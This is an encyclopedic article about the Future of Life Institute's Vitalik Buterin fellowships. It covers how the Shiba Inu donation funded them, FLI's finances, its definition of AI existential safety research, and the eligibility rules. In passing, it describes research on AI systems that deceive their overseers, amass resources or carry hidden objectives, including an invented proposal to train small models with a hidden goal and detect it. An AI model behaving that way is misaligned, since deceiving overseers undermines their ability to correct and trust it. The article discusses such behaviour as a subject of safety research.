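# The Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships in AI Existential Safety

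## The donation and how research degrees are paid for

The Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships in AI Existential Safety pay early-career researchers to study how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and how to prevent one. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, has run them since 2021 and named them after the programmer whose gift of cryptocurrency made them possible. FLI says the PhD fellowship is for students who plan to do this research and for existing PhD students who would otherwise have no funding for it. The postdoctoral fellowship, described on FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page, is for people who already hold a doctorate. The latest deadlines were 21 November 2025 and 5 January 2026. FLI has paused the programme to reconsider its direction and is taking no applications in autumn 2026. It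 has given no date for a decision.

FLI was founded in 2014. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its executive director is Anthony Aguirre. It makes grants and lobbies governments about the dangers of powerful technologies, mainly AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It was small for its first seven years. According to the tax returns on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, it never received more than $3.3 million in contributions in a year before 2021, and it received $481,825 in 2020.

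FLI is most concerned with existential risk. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, defined existential risks as events that could cause human extinction or "permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential". Strictly, the event is an existential catastrophe, and the existential risk is the chance that it happens. A permanent collapse of civilisation would qualify even if some people survived, but a war that killed millions and left the survivors able to rebuild would not.

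### Who pays for a PhD or a postdoc

A doctorate in computer science takes five years or more in the United States and three or four in much of Europe. Someone other than the student usually pays the tuition and a living allowance, called a stipend. The source of this funding has a good deal of influence on what the student studies.

In American computer science, the professor who supervises a student's research degree usually pays for it from grants. The professor proposes a project to a government agency, a company or a foundation, and if it is funded, hires students as research assistants. The professor must then deliver results on that project. A student who wants to study instead whether a future AI system might deceive the people overseeing it can do so only if the professor has a grant that covers the question or is willing to interpret one broadly enough to include it.

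Students can also earn the stipend by teaching. The department pays them to run classes and mark work, and has no particular interest in their thesis topic, but teaching often takes up to twenty hours a week. Universities also give fellowships of their own, which have few conditions, but many departments use them to attract new students and the money may stop after a year or two.

Outside fellowships, including Buterin's, are another source of funding. A government body, company or foundation chooses the student directly, and the student brings the money along. The best-known American example is the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, which gives three years of support. Because such a student costs the advisor almost nothing, a professor with no grant for AI safety can take on someone who wants to work on it.

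A student with an outside fellowship still needs an advisor who is willing to supervise the topic and able to judge the work. The funder may also restrict the subject, as FLI does by paying only for AI existential safety research. But the student chooses that restriction by applying, rather than having to work on whatever project the advisor has a grant for.

This makes it hard to say how much research a fellowship adds. Many strong departments promise their doctoral students several years of pay. A fellow at one of them would probably have earned a PhD anyway, in which case FLI's money has paid for a change of topic or freedom from teaching rather than an extra researcher. FLI's wording allows for this with existing students, who need only lack funding for this particular work. The page sets no such test for new students. The number of fellows is therefore not the number of people who would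 otherwise have stayed out of the field.

A postdoc is a temporary research job after the PhD, typically lasting one to three years, and its funding is less secure than a PhD student's. Most postdocs work for a professor who hired them with grant money to do what the grant promised, and they can't usually support themselves by teaching when that money ends. A researcher with a personal fellowship already has a salary and a plan, and looks for a professor to act as host, or mentor. Researchers tend to keep the topic they choose at this stage, since academic departments hire largely on what a candidate has published by the end of the postdoc.

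### The Shiba Inu gift

Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain network with its own currency, ether. Anyone can create a token on Ethereum and send it to anyone else without the recipient's consent. The makers of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a dog-themed memecoin, sent Buterin a huge quantity of it unasked. Memecoins have no business or income behind them, so their prices depend on demand, which was very high in early 2021.

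Buterin described the donation in a post on X on 13 March 2026, where he also explained his disagreement with FLI over its later direction. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that quoted the post on its news page, he sold some of the tokens for ether and gave the rest to charity. Half of the donation went to CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid-19 relief in India, and half to FLI.

Several figures circulate for how much FLI received, and people confuse them. InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks non-profits and their donors, puts the donation at $665.8 million in its profile *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. Buterin wrote that he had expected FLI "to cash out at most $10–25M" and that it managed "something like $500M". MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026) gives $1 billion in its headline, but puts FLI's actual proceeds at roughly $500 million.

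The $665.8 million is a nominal value, meaning the number of tokens multiplied by the market price. Nominal value is a poor guide to what a seller can collect when few people trade the token in large amounts. The market price comes from the most recent trades, which may have been tiny. A large sale uses up the buyers willing to pay that price, and the remaining tokens have to be sold for less.

The effect is easy to calculate for the automated pools in which much of the trading in new Ethereum tokens takes place. Suppose a pool holds T tokens and E ether. In the most common design, the product of the two quantities has to stay constant, and the quoted price of one token is E/T. Ignoring fees, a seller who puts in n tokens takes out

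E × n / (T + n)

ether. If the seller brings as many tokens as the pool already holds, their nominal value is E, but the seller receives only half of that and the quoted price falls to a quarter of what it was. With nine times as many tokens as the pool holds, the nominal value is 9E and the seller receives 0.9E, a tenth of it. However many tokens the seller brings, the proceeds can never exceed E, the ether in the pool.

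Buterin guessed $10–25 million because he thought there was "no way the SHIB market is deep enough" to absorb more. That reasoning assumes one seller making one sale in one pool. Someone who sells gradually and in several markets gives new buyers time to arrive, but risks the price collapsing in the meantime. FLI found far more demand than Buterin had thought possible.

FLI's tax return for 2021 gives some support to both larger figures. FLI reported contributions of $670.5 million. The data on ProPublica's page don't include donors' names, but a gift of $665.8 million would fit, leaving just under $5 million from everyone else. That remainder is more than FLI had raised in any earlier year, so the match isn't proof. FLI also reported a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets. If the whole loss came from SHIB, which the data don't show, FLI collected about $542 million. Its net assets at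 the end of the year were $537.1 million. Either sum is close enough to "something like $500M" for a figure recalled five years later.

Both numbers can appear in one tax return because FLI, like other charities, records a gift in kind at its fair value on the day it arrives and enters any later shortfall as a loss. The $665.8 million figure is therefore a reasonable measure of what Buterin gave, but it overstates what FLI had to spend.

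### The $25 million programme

By the start of July 2021, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had announced a multi-year programme of grants worth $25 million. This was about a twentieth of what Buterin says FLI realised from his donation, and the top of the range he says he had expected it to realise. FLI credited Buterin and the "Shiba Inu community", which it described as an experiment in spontaneous community building with hundreds of thousands of members. It said it would pay the grants in dollars.

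The programme was much broader than AI. FLI wanted to fund work that directly reduced existential risk, such as ensuring that increasingly powerful AI is "aligned with humanity's interests". It also wanted to fund work on international cooperation, on threats to that cooperation (such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and an arms race in autonomous weapons), and on hopeful visions of the future that countries might share. FLI argued that the greatest risks receive very little money and attention relative to their importance, but the announcement contains no figures to support this.

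FLI answered one objection, that it is naive to expect humanity to refrain from building destructive technologies. It pointed out that several countries had biological weapons programmes around 1970 and that international law now forbids such weapons. This example shows that governments can agree to a ban, but it is weaker evidence that they will comply with one, since the Soviet Union continued a large secret programme after signing the treaty.

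FLI planned to fund projects through Shiba Inu Grants and people through Buterin Fellowships. Its first, tentative list of fellowships included summer programmes for high-school pupils and internships for undergraduates, as well as support for graduate students and postdocs. The most definite plan was for a "Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship for AI Safety", which would open in September and pay computer scientists for three years at institutions of their choice. The technical fellowships that FLI went on to run were for PhD students and postdocs, and by then the name had changed from "AI Safety" to the narrower "AI Existential Safety". FLI also narrowed its description of the money, calling the whole $25 million an "AI Existential Safety Grants Program" in the notes to a podcast with Tegmark and its grants staff. Tegmark said in that episode that a grant early in his career had changed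 its course, which may help to explain why FLI chose to fund people as well as projects.

Four technical terms come up often in the fellows' work. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can use this ability to answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Interpretability is the study of how the inner workings of a trained model produce its output.

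### Where the rest of the money went

In *Finances*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls Buterin's donation "large and unconditional" and says that part of it serves as an endowment, a reserve invested and drawn on over many years. FLI also says that Buterin, by far its largest donor, has no formal or informal role in its decisions. The fellowships carry his name, but FLI chose to create them and set their rules.

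Most of the reserve left FLI's own books within a year. The table below gives figures in millions of dollars. The 2021 figures come from ProPublica, the 2022 figures from a statement by FLI, the 2023 and 2024 figures from FLI's *Audited Financial Statements*, and the 2025 figures from FLI's *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Contributions received | Total spending | Grants to organisations | Net assets at year end |
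|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | not itemised | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 4.3 |

The account was emptied in 2022, when FLI lost $150.8 million on its investments and gave $372.7 million to other organisations. It raised only $21,898 that year, so nearly all the grant money must have come from the reserve that Buterin's gift had created.

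The largest grant that can be traced is the $162.6 million FLI gave to set up the Lightcone Foundation, whose leadership overlapped with FLI's. Tegmark was president, Aguirre was secretary and the FLI board member Jaan Tallinn was a director. Lightcone's 2022 tax return, republished on the site Siviq, lists one grant that year, of $10 million, to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends later grants. Lightcone ended 2022 with $147.7 million.

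Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a page in a directory of grant-makers, lists a further $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation, another related organisation. Kindora dates both this grant and Lightcone's to 2025, which is wrong for Lightcone's and almost certainly for this one too. Its list also omits at least $150 million of what FLI gave away in 2022, since all the FLI grants on it, from every year, add up to about $220 million. American charities have to name their main recipients in their tax returns, and Kindora's list is plainly incomplete, so the omission needn't imply secrecy, but the list doesn't show where the rest of the money went.

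Some of the money has since come back. In 2025 Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million, 99% of FLI's revenue for the year. Something similar seems to have happened earlier. In 2024 FLI received $21.05 million as investments, and subtracting this from its contributions leaves $86,620. On its finance page FLI put its income from individual and new donors that year at $85,000 and said that its endowment had covered the rest of its spending. The same subtraction for 2023 leaves $624,714, exactly the income that InfluenceWatch says FLI claimed for that year. FLI evidently regards these transfers as its own endowment returning. The last column of the table, read alone, makes FLI look like a charity that had nearly run out of money, but it had a large reserve held elsewhere.

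### What the fellowships cost

None of these documents gives a total for the fellowships. FLI's finance page divides its 2024 spending of $17 million into broad categories, including 49% for grants to other organisations and 20% for staff, but has no category for fellows. FLI's accounts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 don't list fellows separately either.

The detailed return for 2024 doesn't clearly identify any fellowship payments. The copy on Siviq lists twelve organisations that received grants from FLI. None of them is a university, and FLI labelled none of the grants as a fellowship. The closest match is $365,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that assists academic groups, for collaboration with a research centre. FLI also reported about $1.05 million in grants abroad, listed by region, and $125,000 in grants to individuals in the United States. Those totals could include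 fellowship payments. The payments could also have passed through a donor-advised fund, in which case the universities would not appear in FLI's return. The only grant on Kindora's list that mentions an AI fellowship is $161,865 to the Good Ventures Foundation, a separate philanthropy, for a programme supporting machine-learning researchers.

These records are therefore not enough to work out how much of the $25 million went to fellows, whether FLI kept to that figure, or how much it spent per researcher. Any comparison with other ways of funding the same work would have to start with spending per researcher.

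FLI's partner in the programme is the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF), according to *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*, a notice on the funding-news site Research Connect. BAIF has ties to FLI. Cause IQ's *Beneficial Ai Foundation* profile lists Tegmark as its president, and FLI's 2025 accounts list it as a related organisation that owed FLI $163,034 for shared costs. Grantable's *Beneficial Ai Foundation* page reports that BAIF held $721,000 in 2024 and made two grants that year, totalling $360,000. Even if both grants went to fellows, they would support only a handful of doctoral students for a year at American costs.

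## What FLI counts as AI existential safety research

The fellowships fund only AI existential safety research, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) defines on its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page. The same definition applies to postdocs. A proposal needs to fit only one of two categories. The first is analysis of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and which research would make one less likely. The second is technical research that would itself reduce the risk. Gilgallon (2021) reported in *FLI November 2021 Newsletter* that an external panel was reviewing the first applications, so people outside FLI had to decide which proposals fit the definition.

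### Analysing the risk

The analysis branch covers research on the "most probable ways" AI could cause an existential catastrophe. That wording discourages far-fetched scenarios, but AI has never caused such a catastrophe, so there is no record from which to judge which scenarios are likely. Applicants have to persuade reviewers by argument that their scenario is probable.

FLI gives two examples. The first is work that sets out a group of technical problems and argues that solving them would reduce the risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) does this at length for 29 research directions. For each direction, it describes a scenario in which the research might help humanity survive, some existing work to build on, and the harm the research might do as a side effect. The second example is work arguing that existing lists of problems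 are misguided.

The other example is to specify properties of AI systems that make a catastrophe much more or less likely, and to find ways of measuring them. Critch and Krueger proposed one such property, which they called prepotence. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), an essay about their paper, explains that deploying a prepotent AI would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that humanity would be unable to stop it. To fit FLI's example fully, a proposal would also need a way to measure how close a given system is to prepotence. This is much harder than defining the property, because nobody can safely test for it by deploying the system.

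The general wording of this branch doesn't require the research to be technical, but both examples concern technical problems or properties of AI systems. FLI also had a separate fellowship for US-China AI governance, so a thesis on treaty law would probably not have qualified for a Buterin Fellowship.

### Reducing the risk

The technical branch covers work that could, "if successful", help reduce the existential risk from "highly impactful AI technology" to "extremely low levels". Because of the words "if successful", reviewers can accept a method that will probably fail, provided its success would matter enough. "Highly impactful" means that the work has to be relevant to very powerful systems, even if the student experiments on weak ones. Critch and Krueger considered the AI in use in 2020 too limited to threaten humanity's existence.

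FLI doesn't put a number on "extremely low". Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave a calculation that shows why the level might have to be very low indeed. Suppose that people hand a task to an AI system, or a company deploys one somewhere new, a million times in all. If each operation has the same independent chance p of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them avoid it is

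p^1,000,000

For the chance of getting through every operation to reach even 55%, p has to be about 0.9999994, a failure rate of roughly six in ten million. If one operation in a million fails, that chance is 37%. A method that works 99.9% of the time, though excellent for most purposes, would make disaster practically certain here. In a reply to comments on the post, Critch described a total existential risk below 3% or 1% as tolerable.

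A thesis doesn't have to achieve this alone, because FLI asks only that the research could "assist". FLI leaves reviewers to decide how much assistance is enough.

FLI lists five kinds of work that belong in this branch. The first is interpretability and verification, where verification means proving or systematically checking that a system has a certain property. Such work counts only "to the extent that it facilitates analysis of" whether the system's future behaviour could cause an existential catastrophe, possibly in a different range of situations. Developers can train and test a model on only some of the situations it will meet in use. FLI's condition excludes a tool that tells a bank's customers why a model refused them a loan, which is also interpretability research, because it reveals little about what a much more powerful model would do in untested circumstances.

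FLI puts a similar condition on formalisms, the mathematical frameworks that researchers use to describe advanced AI. The analysis must be relevant to both predicting and mitigating catastrophes. A theorem about idealised decision-makers qualifies only if the applicant can connect it to systems that might be dangerous.

Research on the objectives of AI systems needs no further condition, because FLI's description already includes the danger it would remove. The aim is to give systems objectives that provide no incentive to deceive human overseers or amass large amounts of resources. Either behaviour could help a system achieve almost any goal, even a harmless-sounding one, if people might otherwise switch it off or limit its computing power.

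FLI also counts protecting the integrity of advanced AI against cyberattacks. Defending a model against secret alteration would fit, but using AI to defend an electricity grid would not obviously fit. The last item on the list is solving problems that research in the analysis branch has shown to be important, or building benchmarks, standard tests that let many groups work on the same problem. One student's argument that a problem matters can therefore help another get funding to solve it. FLI doesn't specify whose arguments count, so applicants have a wide choice of problems.

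### Ordinary safety and ordinary progress

FLI says two kinds of work "do not automatically count" as AI existential safety research. One is preventing harms smaller than an existential catastrophe, such as crashes by self-driving cars or racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending. The other is making AI more competent in general. FLI's examples include improving generative models, which produce text, images or other data resembling their training data, and developing agents that can pursue a goal when they see only part of their environment, as a poker player does.

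Neither is banned outright, and either can count if it belongs to "a coherent plan for generalizing and applying" it to minimise existential risk. A result generalises if it carries over from the system studied to the kind of system that might cause a catastrophe. It can be applied if someone can use it there to lower the risk. Adding a closing paragraph about the future of humanity would not meet either condition.

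Critch and Krueger had already explained why a funder might want this exception. Methods for making today's self-driving cars safe could improve existential safety if they also worked on much more capable AI, but otherwise they might create a false sense of security and make matters worse. Critch and Krueger also wrote that failures of fairness, accountability and transparency, which don't usually threaten anyone's physical safety, could threaten humanity's existence if AI became powerful enough and people governed it badly.

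FLI gives no reason for excluding general competence. Presumably it didn't want to subsidise work that companies already pay for on a huge scale and that makes AI more powerful, since it worries about powerful AI. Critch and Krueger pointed out that safe and powerful AI could help prevent other existential catastrophes by automating precautions against them. But this depends on the AI being safe, and a student who works only on making AI more powerful does not help make it safe.

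### Four invented proposals

FLI hasn't ruled on any of the proposals below, so the verdicts are only readings of its wording.

A student plans to train small language models to pursue a hidden objective in situations that don't occur in training. She will then look for signs of the objective in the models' internal workings before it affects their behaviour. Her project qualifies under the sentence on interpretability, because her method is meant to show what a model would do in new situations, and the behaviour she is studying is deception. FLI also mentions deception in its sentence on objectives, but that sentence is about designing objectives that don't encourage it, whereas she is trying to detect it.

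Another student wants to correct a program that wrongly labels black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than it does white ones. The project fails under the sentence on non-existential catastrophes, which mentions almost exactly this work. He could try to use the exception by borrowing an argument from Critch, who thought that fairness research responds to a public demand that AI be fair, shows that companies can meet it, and so makes it easier for governments to impose stricter demands later. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, commenting on Critch's post, objected that many demands for accountability will be unjust and do little for existential safety. Even if Critch is right, the benefit comes through politics, and FLI wants a plan for generalising the research itself. The student would have a better chance if he could explain how his correction would work on a far more capable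 system and which catastrophe it would help to prevent.

A proposal for a generative model that produces sharper images with less computing power is an easier case, because the sentence on general competence excludes it. Adding that safety researchers would benefit from better models wouldn't change this, since everybody else would benefit too and that isn't a plan for minimising existential risk.

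Robustness is the difficult case. Suppose a student wants to make models behave reliably when conditions change, and will test her method on medical scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. If she wants to prevent misdiagnoses, the work addresses a non-existential harm. If she only wants higher scores, it improves general competence. But if she wants to know whether a system that behaves well under testing will still do so once it has far more power, and can explain why her results would carry over, the work fits FLI's general sentence on technical research. Her first year of experiments could be the same in all three cases, so whether the work qualifies depends on FLI's sentence about a coherent plan.

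People who share FLI's aim disagree about even the best version of this proposal. Critch rated research on robustness to changed conditions 1 out of 10 for its helpfulness to existential safety because he expected companies to use it mainly to release products sooner. In his model, a company launches a system once it reaches a certain level of reliability, so better research leads to an earlier launch but not a more reliable system at launch.

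Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied in the comments on Critch's post that companies weigh reliability against other qualities. If they launch once reliability plus speed reaches a set level, research that improves reliability will lead them to launch systems that are more reliable but slower. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. Christiano also argued that the basic goal of robustness research is to find out whether a system will always have some property, even though developers can test for it only during training. This goal is close to what FLI wants from interpretability and verification.

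Neither man offered data on how companies decide when to launch. A review panel would have to judge the student's proposal without knowing which of them was right.

### Where the term came from

FLI took up a term that Andrew Critch and David Krueger had already tried to establish. In 2020 Critch was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Their paper *ARCHES* is explicitly about existential safety and has a section on how this differs from the safety of current systems. It is difficult to say who first used the phrase. In *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, an undated collection of forum posts, Critch says he had been promoting "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety" for about five years, with "x" standing for "existential".

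In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said that people worried about extinction began using "AI safety" as a euphemism when the subject became respectable in the mid-2010s. Some of them then claimed that self-driving cars had nothing to do with AI safety, which made no sense to people who considered preventing crashes part of safety. Critch wanted "safety" to keep its ordinary meaning and "existential safety" to mean keeping humanity in existence.

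FLI launched the fellowships the following year, using Critch's term. *ARCHES* probably had some influence on FLI's definition, which doesn't credit the paper but uses the same contrast with self-driving cars. FLI had also discussed the paper with Critch at length. By the time *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a book chapter on the history of the subject, was written, AI existential safety had become the name of a field, which the chapter describes as still very young.

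FLI's meaning is broader than Critch and Krueger's. They restricted their paper to human extinction because it is a relatively concrete outcome that nearly everyone agrees is bad. FLI follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to popularise the idea of existential risk. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* gives futures of deep suffering, or ones in which humanity can't escape from a bad system, as examples of what Bostrom's meaning adds. Critch preferred to call these "societal-scale risks", so that researchers could work on them without first agreeing on whether they were as bad as extinction. Within months he broadened his own usage in his post on research areas, defining AI existential safety as preventing risks at least comparable to extinction in moral significance.

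The broader meaning lets FLI fund work on risks such as a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, but it is harder to apply. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to. She discusses, among other choices, whether to define it by a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under a worldwide dictatorship that people could overthrow but almost certainly never will, humanity has kept its potential, in the sense that a good future is still possible, but has lost nearly all its expected value. FLI's definition refers to potential, so on a strict reading this might not count as an existential catastrophe. The distinction makes no difference for most technical proposals. A method that stops an AI from deceiving its overseers, for example, would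 help under either definition.

### Has the definition changed?

FLI's main wording has stayed the same since the first call in 2021. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) summarised the subject as "things that are aimed at reducing existential risk from AI" and referred readers to FLI for "a more precise specification". Chen (2022) announced the following year's call in *The Vitalik Buterin Fellowship in AI Existential Safety is open for applications!*, describing both branches in the words FLI still used in 2025.

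The examples and exclusions have been stable since at least March 2023, the date of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023). How closely they match those of 2021 is less certain. The page for the 2025 call makes only one substantive change to the 2023 document. It adds that FLI considers the excluded work on smaller harms "valuable" but "simply outside the scope of this fellowship", which changes the tone of the definition but not who can be funded.

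### Is it a good way to define a field?

The definition is explicit enough that a student can see what to propose and show a prospective advisor what the fellowship would fund. This should be especially useful when the advisor has never worked on existential risk.

It also makes it harder to relabel ordinary work. On the podcast, Critch suggested reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda, while pretending to find existential risk ridiculous. He said it still reads perfectly well because its examples are about things like robots knocking over vases. Critch considered this a strength, since it made the agenda acceptable to people who disagreed about extinction. But it is a problem for a funder who cares only about extinction-level risks, because a great deal of work that would happen anyway could qualify as "AI safety". *The Failed Strategy of Artificial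 Intelligence Doomers*, an essay about the people most worried about extinction, claims that groups with smaller concerns "co-opted" the name. This is rather unfair to people who used "safety" in its usual sense, but it shows why FLI might want a narrower term.

FLI's exception weakens this protection because it depends so heavily on applicants' stated intentions. A coherent plan takes little effort to write. Reviewers can check whether it makes sense, but they can't easily check whether the student believes it or will still be following it in the fourth year. The definition also gives an advantage to applicants who already know how people in this field talk.

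In his post on research areas, Critch instead scored each area's helpfulness by considering who was likely to use the work and what they would do with it. He explicitly did not assume that only people with good intentions would use the results. The table compares some of his scores, which he called "entirely subjective", with a reading of FLI's definition. Computational social choice, one of the areas in the table, is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision.

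| Research area | Critch's score for helpfulness, 2020 | Treatment under FLI's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8/10 | Counts if it helps to predict catastrophic behaviour |
| Accountability | 8/10 | Not mentioned |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | Not mentioned |
| Fairness | 6/10 | Needs a coherent plan |
| Foundations of agency | 3/10 | Can count as a formalism |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | Can count as work on objectives |
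| Robustness to changed conditions | 1/10 | Depends on the purpose |

FLI's definition and Critch's views have little in common besides their support for interpretability. Critch rated fairness far above preference learning, the study of how machines can learn what people want, while FLI's definition is much more favorable to preference learning. He thought companies would use preference learning mostly to sell things. He also considered alignment research generally unhelpful to existential safety, because he expected it to speed up the release of powerful AI and leave less time to negotiate treaties. He was more worried that many systems, each doing what its owner wants, could interact to produce something like pollution, which nobody wants but everyone has a reason to add to.

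Christiano defended alignment with a simpler argument. Very competent AI systems might try to do things that no one wants, and this becomes less likely if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do. FLI's examples fit this view better than Critch's, since they include work on objectives without further conditions. But a student could also argue that Critch was right under the analysis branch. FLI has defined the goal fairly clearly while leaving experts free to disagree about how to reach it, which seems sensible for a field with so little evidence about what works.

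The last objection is that the definition may put off otherwise sympathetic researchers. Critch and Krueger noted that sensational media coverage of existential risk had already deterred some academics. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a forum post, argues that the division between present and existential harms is overstated. It attributes both to the concentration of power in and through AI, and says both would stop if companies stopped building and deploying AI systems. On that view, FLI's exclusion of smaller harms separates people who should be working together.

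Critch wanted the separate term but shared some of this concern. He warned on the podcast that getting angry with colleagues for working on unfair lending, because extinction is worse, slows computer scientists' efforts to take any harm seriously. FLI later called such work "valuable", which may help. But a student who works on fairness still can't get the fellowship unless she also shows how her research would prevent an existential catastrophe.

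## Eligibility, money and conditions

To win a Buterin Fellowship, a PhD student needs a proposal that fits the research definition, a place on a doctoral programme and an advisor who supports the research. A postdoc needs a proposal that fits the definition and a mentor willing to act as host. FLI changed some of its terms during the first call, in autumn 2021. The main terms then stayed much the same until the last call, which closed on 21 November 2025 for PhD students and 5 January 2026 for postdocs.

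### Who could apply

FLI announced the fellowships on 21 September 2021 and at first aimed the PhD award at people about to begin a doctorate. Two days later the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the award was for students starting in 2022, not for those already on a programme. CoinDesk's *Future of Life Institute to Launch Vitalik Buterin Fellowships* (2021), a news report from the same week, also gave 2022 as the starting year.

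On 4 October FLI changed its rules to let existing PhD students apply if they would not otherwise have funding for AI existential safety research. It kept the 29 October deadline, so they had 25 days to apply. Without this change, a student who became worried about AI in the second year of a doctorate might have had to leave and start another one to qualify.

By the last call, any graduate student or applicant to PhD programmes could apply. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, called the fellowships "a global program" with no geographic limits on applicants or host universities, and FLI kept this policy in later years.

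The fellowship didn't require a degree in computer science either. When mmfli posted the 2023 call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, the only commenter asked whether people from other fields could apply, and nobody answered there. It seems they could, since the eligibility rules mention no discipline, but a philosopher or an economist would still have had to propose research that fitted FLI's mostly technical definition.

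The first call attracted almost 100 applications from 18 countries, according to Gilgallon. FLI lists nine fellows in the class of 2022, eight of them PhD students, so roughly one applicant in eleven became a fellow. FLI may have made a few more offers that were declined.

### The application

Granted AI's *FLI AI Safety Grants*, a page on a grant-search site, includes the text of the 2025 PhD call. Applicants sent a CV, a research statement, and the names and email addresses of up to three referees. FLI then sent each referee a link to submit a letter of recommendation and answer a short questionnaire about the applicant. Scores from the GRE, a standardised test for admission to graduate school, were optional.

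Applicants wrote a research statement of up to three pages, not counting references. They explained why AI existential safety interested them, gave a technical specification of their proposed research, and discussed why it would reduce existential risk. This discussion could decide whether research on a borderline topic, such as robustness, qualified.

The application favoured people with a definite project, such as testing a method for detecting deception, because they could describe in the technical specification which models to train and what to measure. Someone who thinks the field is asking the wrong questions, and wants to spend a year or two looking for better ones, can't specify the research in advance, because working out what to do is most of it. The analysis branch of FLI's definition does cover such work.

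Current PhD students had to answer an extra question, explaining how the fellowship would let them either continue work on AI existential safety that they had no other money for or switch to such work. They also had to explain why their existing funding didn't allow this work.

A student paid from a medical imaging grant who wants to study deception in language models could apply to switch. A student who already studies deception but whose grant ends next summer could apply to continue. A student whose government fellowship lets her choose her own topic for another two years would have a much weaker case, even if FLI's stipend were higher, because she can already do the research.

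FLI relied largely on students' own accounts of whether their present funding was restrictive, and applicants had an obvious reason to say it was. But the advisor, who also has to deal with FLI, would usually know whether the account was true.

### From shortlist to offer

FLI interviewed shortlisted applicants and, in its 2025 call, promised to make offers by the end of March 2026. This suited people who were also applying to American universities. Most American computer science departments set application deadlines in December, a few weeks after FLI's, and many give successful applicants until 15 April to accept. A new fellow would therefore usually know about the money before choosing a university, though often too late for it to influence which universities offered them a place.

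Even applicants who impressed FLI got the fellowship only if a PhD programme accepted them. FLI refunded shortlisted applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programmes. But applicants had to pay first, and those who missed the shortlist got nothing back, so the refund was less useful to people who couldn't afford to apply widely.

In the early calls, FLI also invited shortlisted applicants to an information session about research groups where they could work on AI existential safety. Chen and Jin, two fellows from the class of 2022, mentioned the session in their notice about that autumn's call, as did mmfli a year later. In 2025, FLI no longer listed it among the benefits. This seems a pity, because a student new to the subject may not know which professors would supervise such work, and FLI wouldn't pay for a PhD without a supervisor.

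A reviewer of the PhD applications wrote in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute*, an undated forum post, that most of the ones they read were of "outstanding quality" and that most came from just a handful of universities. The reviewer concluded that FLI could probably expand the programme without lowering its standards, which is plausible if FLI was turning good people away. But the concentration in a few universities suggests that people elsewhere had either not heard of the fellowship or had no professor nearby who could help them apply, and more money alone wouldn't reach them. The post is one person's impression, without numbers, and its main purpose was to thank FLI.

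### The advisor's confirmation

FLI required a PhD fellow's advisor to confirm that they would support the student's work on AI existential safety. A student with several advisors needed this confirmation from all of them, and a student who changed advisor needed it from the new one to keep the fellowship.

This requirement is sensible because advisors strongly influence what a doctoral student works on and when the thesis is ready. A professor who thinks it silly to worry about human extinction could accept a student who costs nothing and then push the thesis towards the group's usual work. The confirmation at least makes the professor discuss the topic and agree to it.

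First-year students often can't name an advisor because some departments require rotations, in which students spend a few months in each of several research groups before choosing an advisor. FLI therefore asked first-years only for an "existence proof", which meant that one of the professors in such a department had to give the confirmation.

A student might, for example, rotate through the groups of Professors Adams, Baker and Clark. If Adams confirms to FLI that she would support a thesis on detecting deception in language models, Baker and Clark don't have to confirm anything yet. The student can spend the winter in Baker's group and keep the fellowship, even if Baker has no interest in existential risk.

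He has to choose a supervisor in the spring. If he chooses Adams, FLI already has her confirmation. If he chooses Clark, FLI needs Clark's confirmation, and if Adams and Clark supervise him jointly, it needs both. If he chooses Baker and Baker refuses to confirm, he loses the fellowship and has to find another way to pay for the rest of his PhD.

Adams hasn't promised him a place, though. Her group may be full by the spring, or the two of them may have found they work badly together. He would be wise to discuss the topic with Baker and Clark before the rotations start, instead of relying on the one professor FLI asked for.

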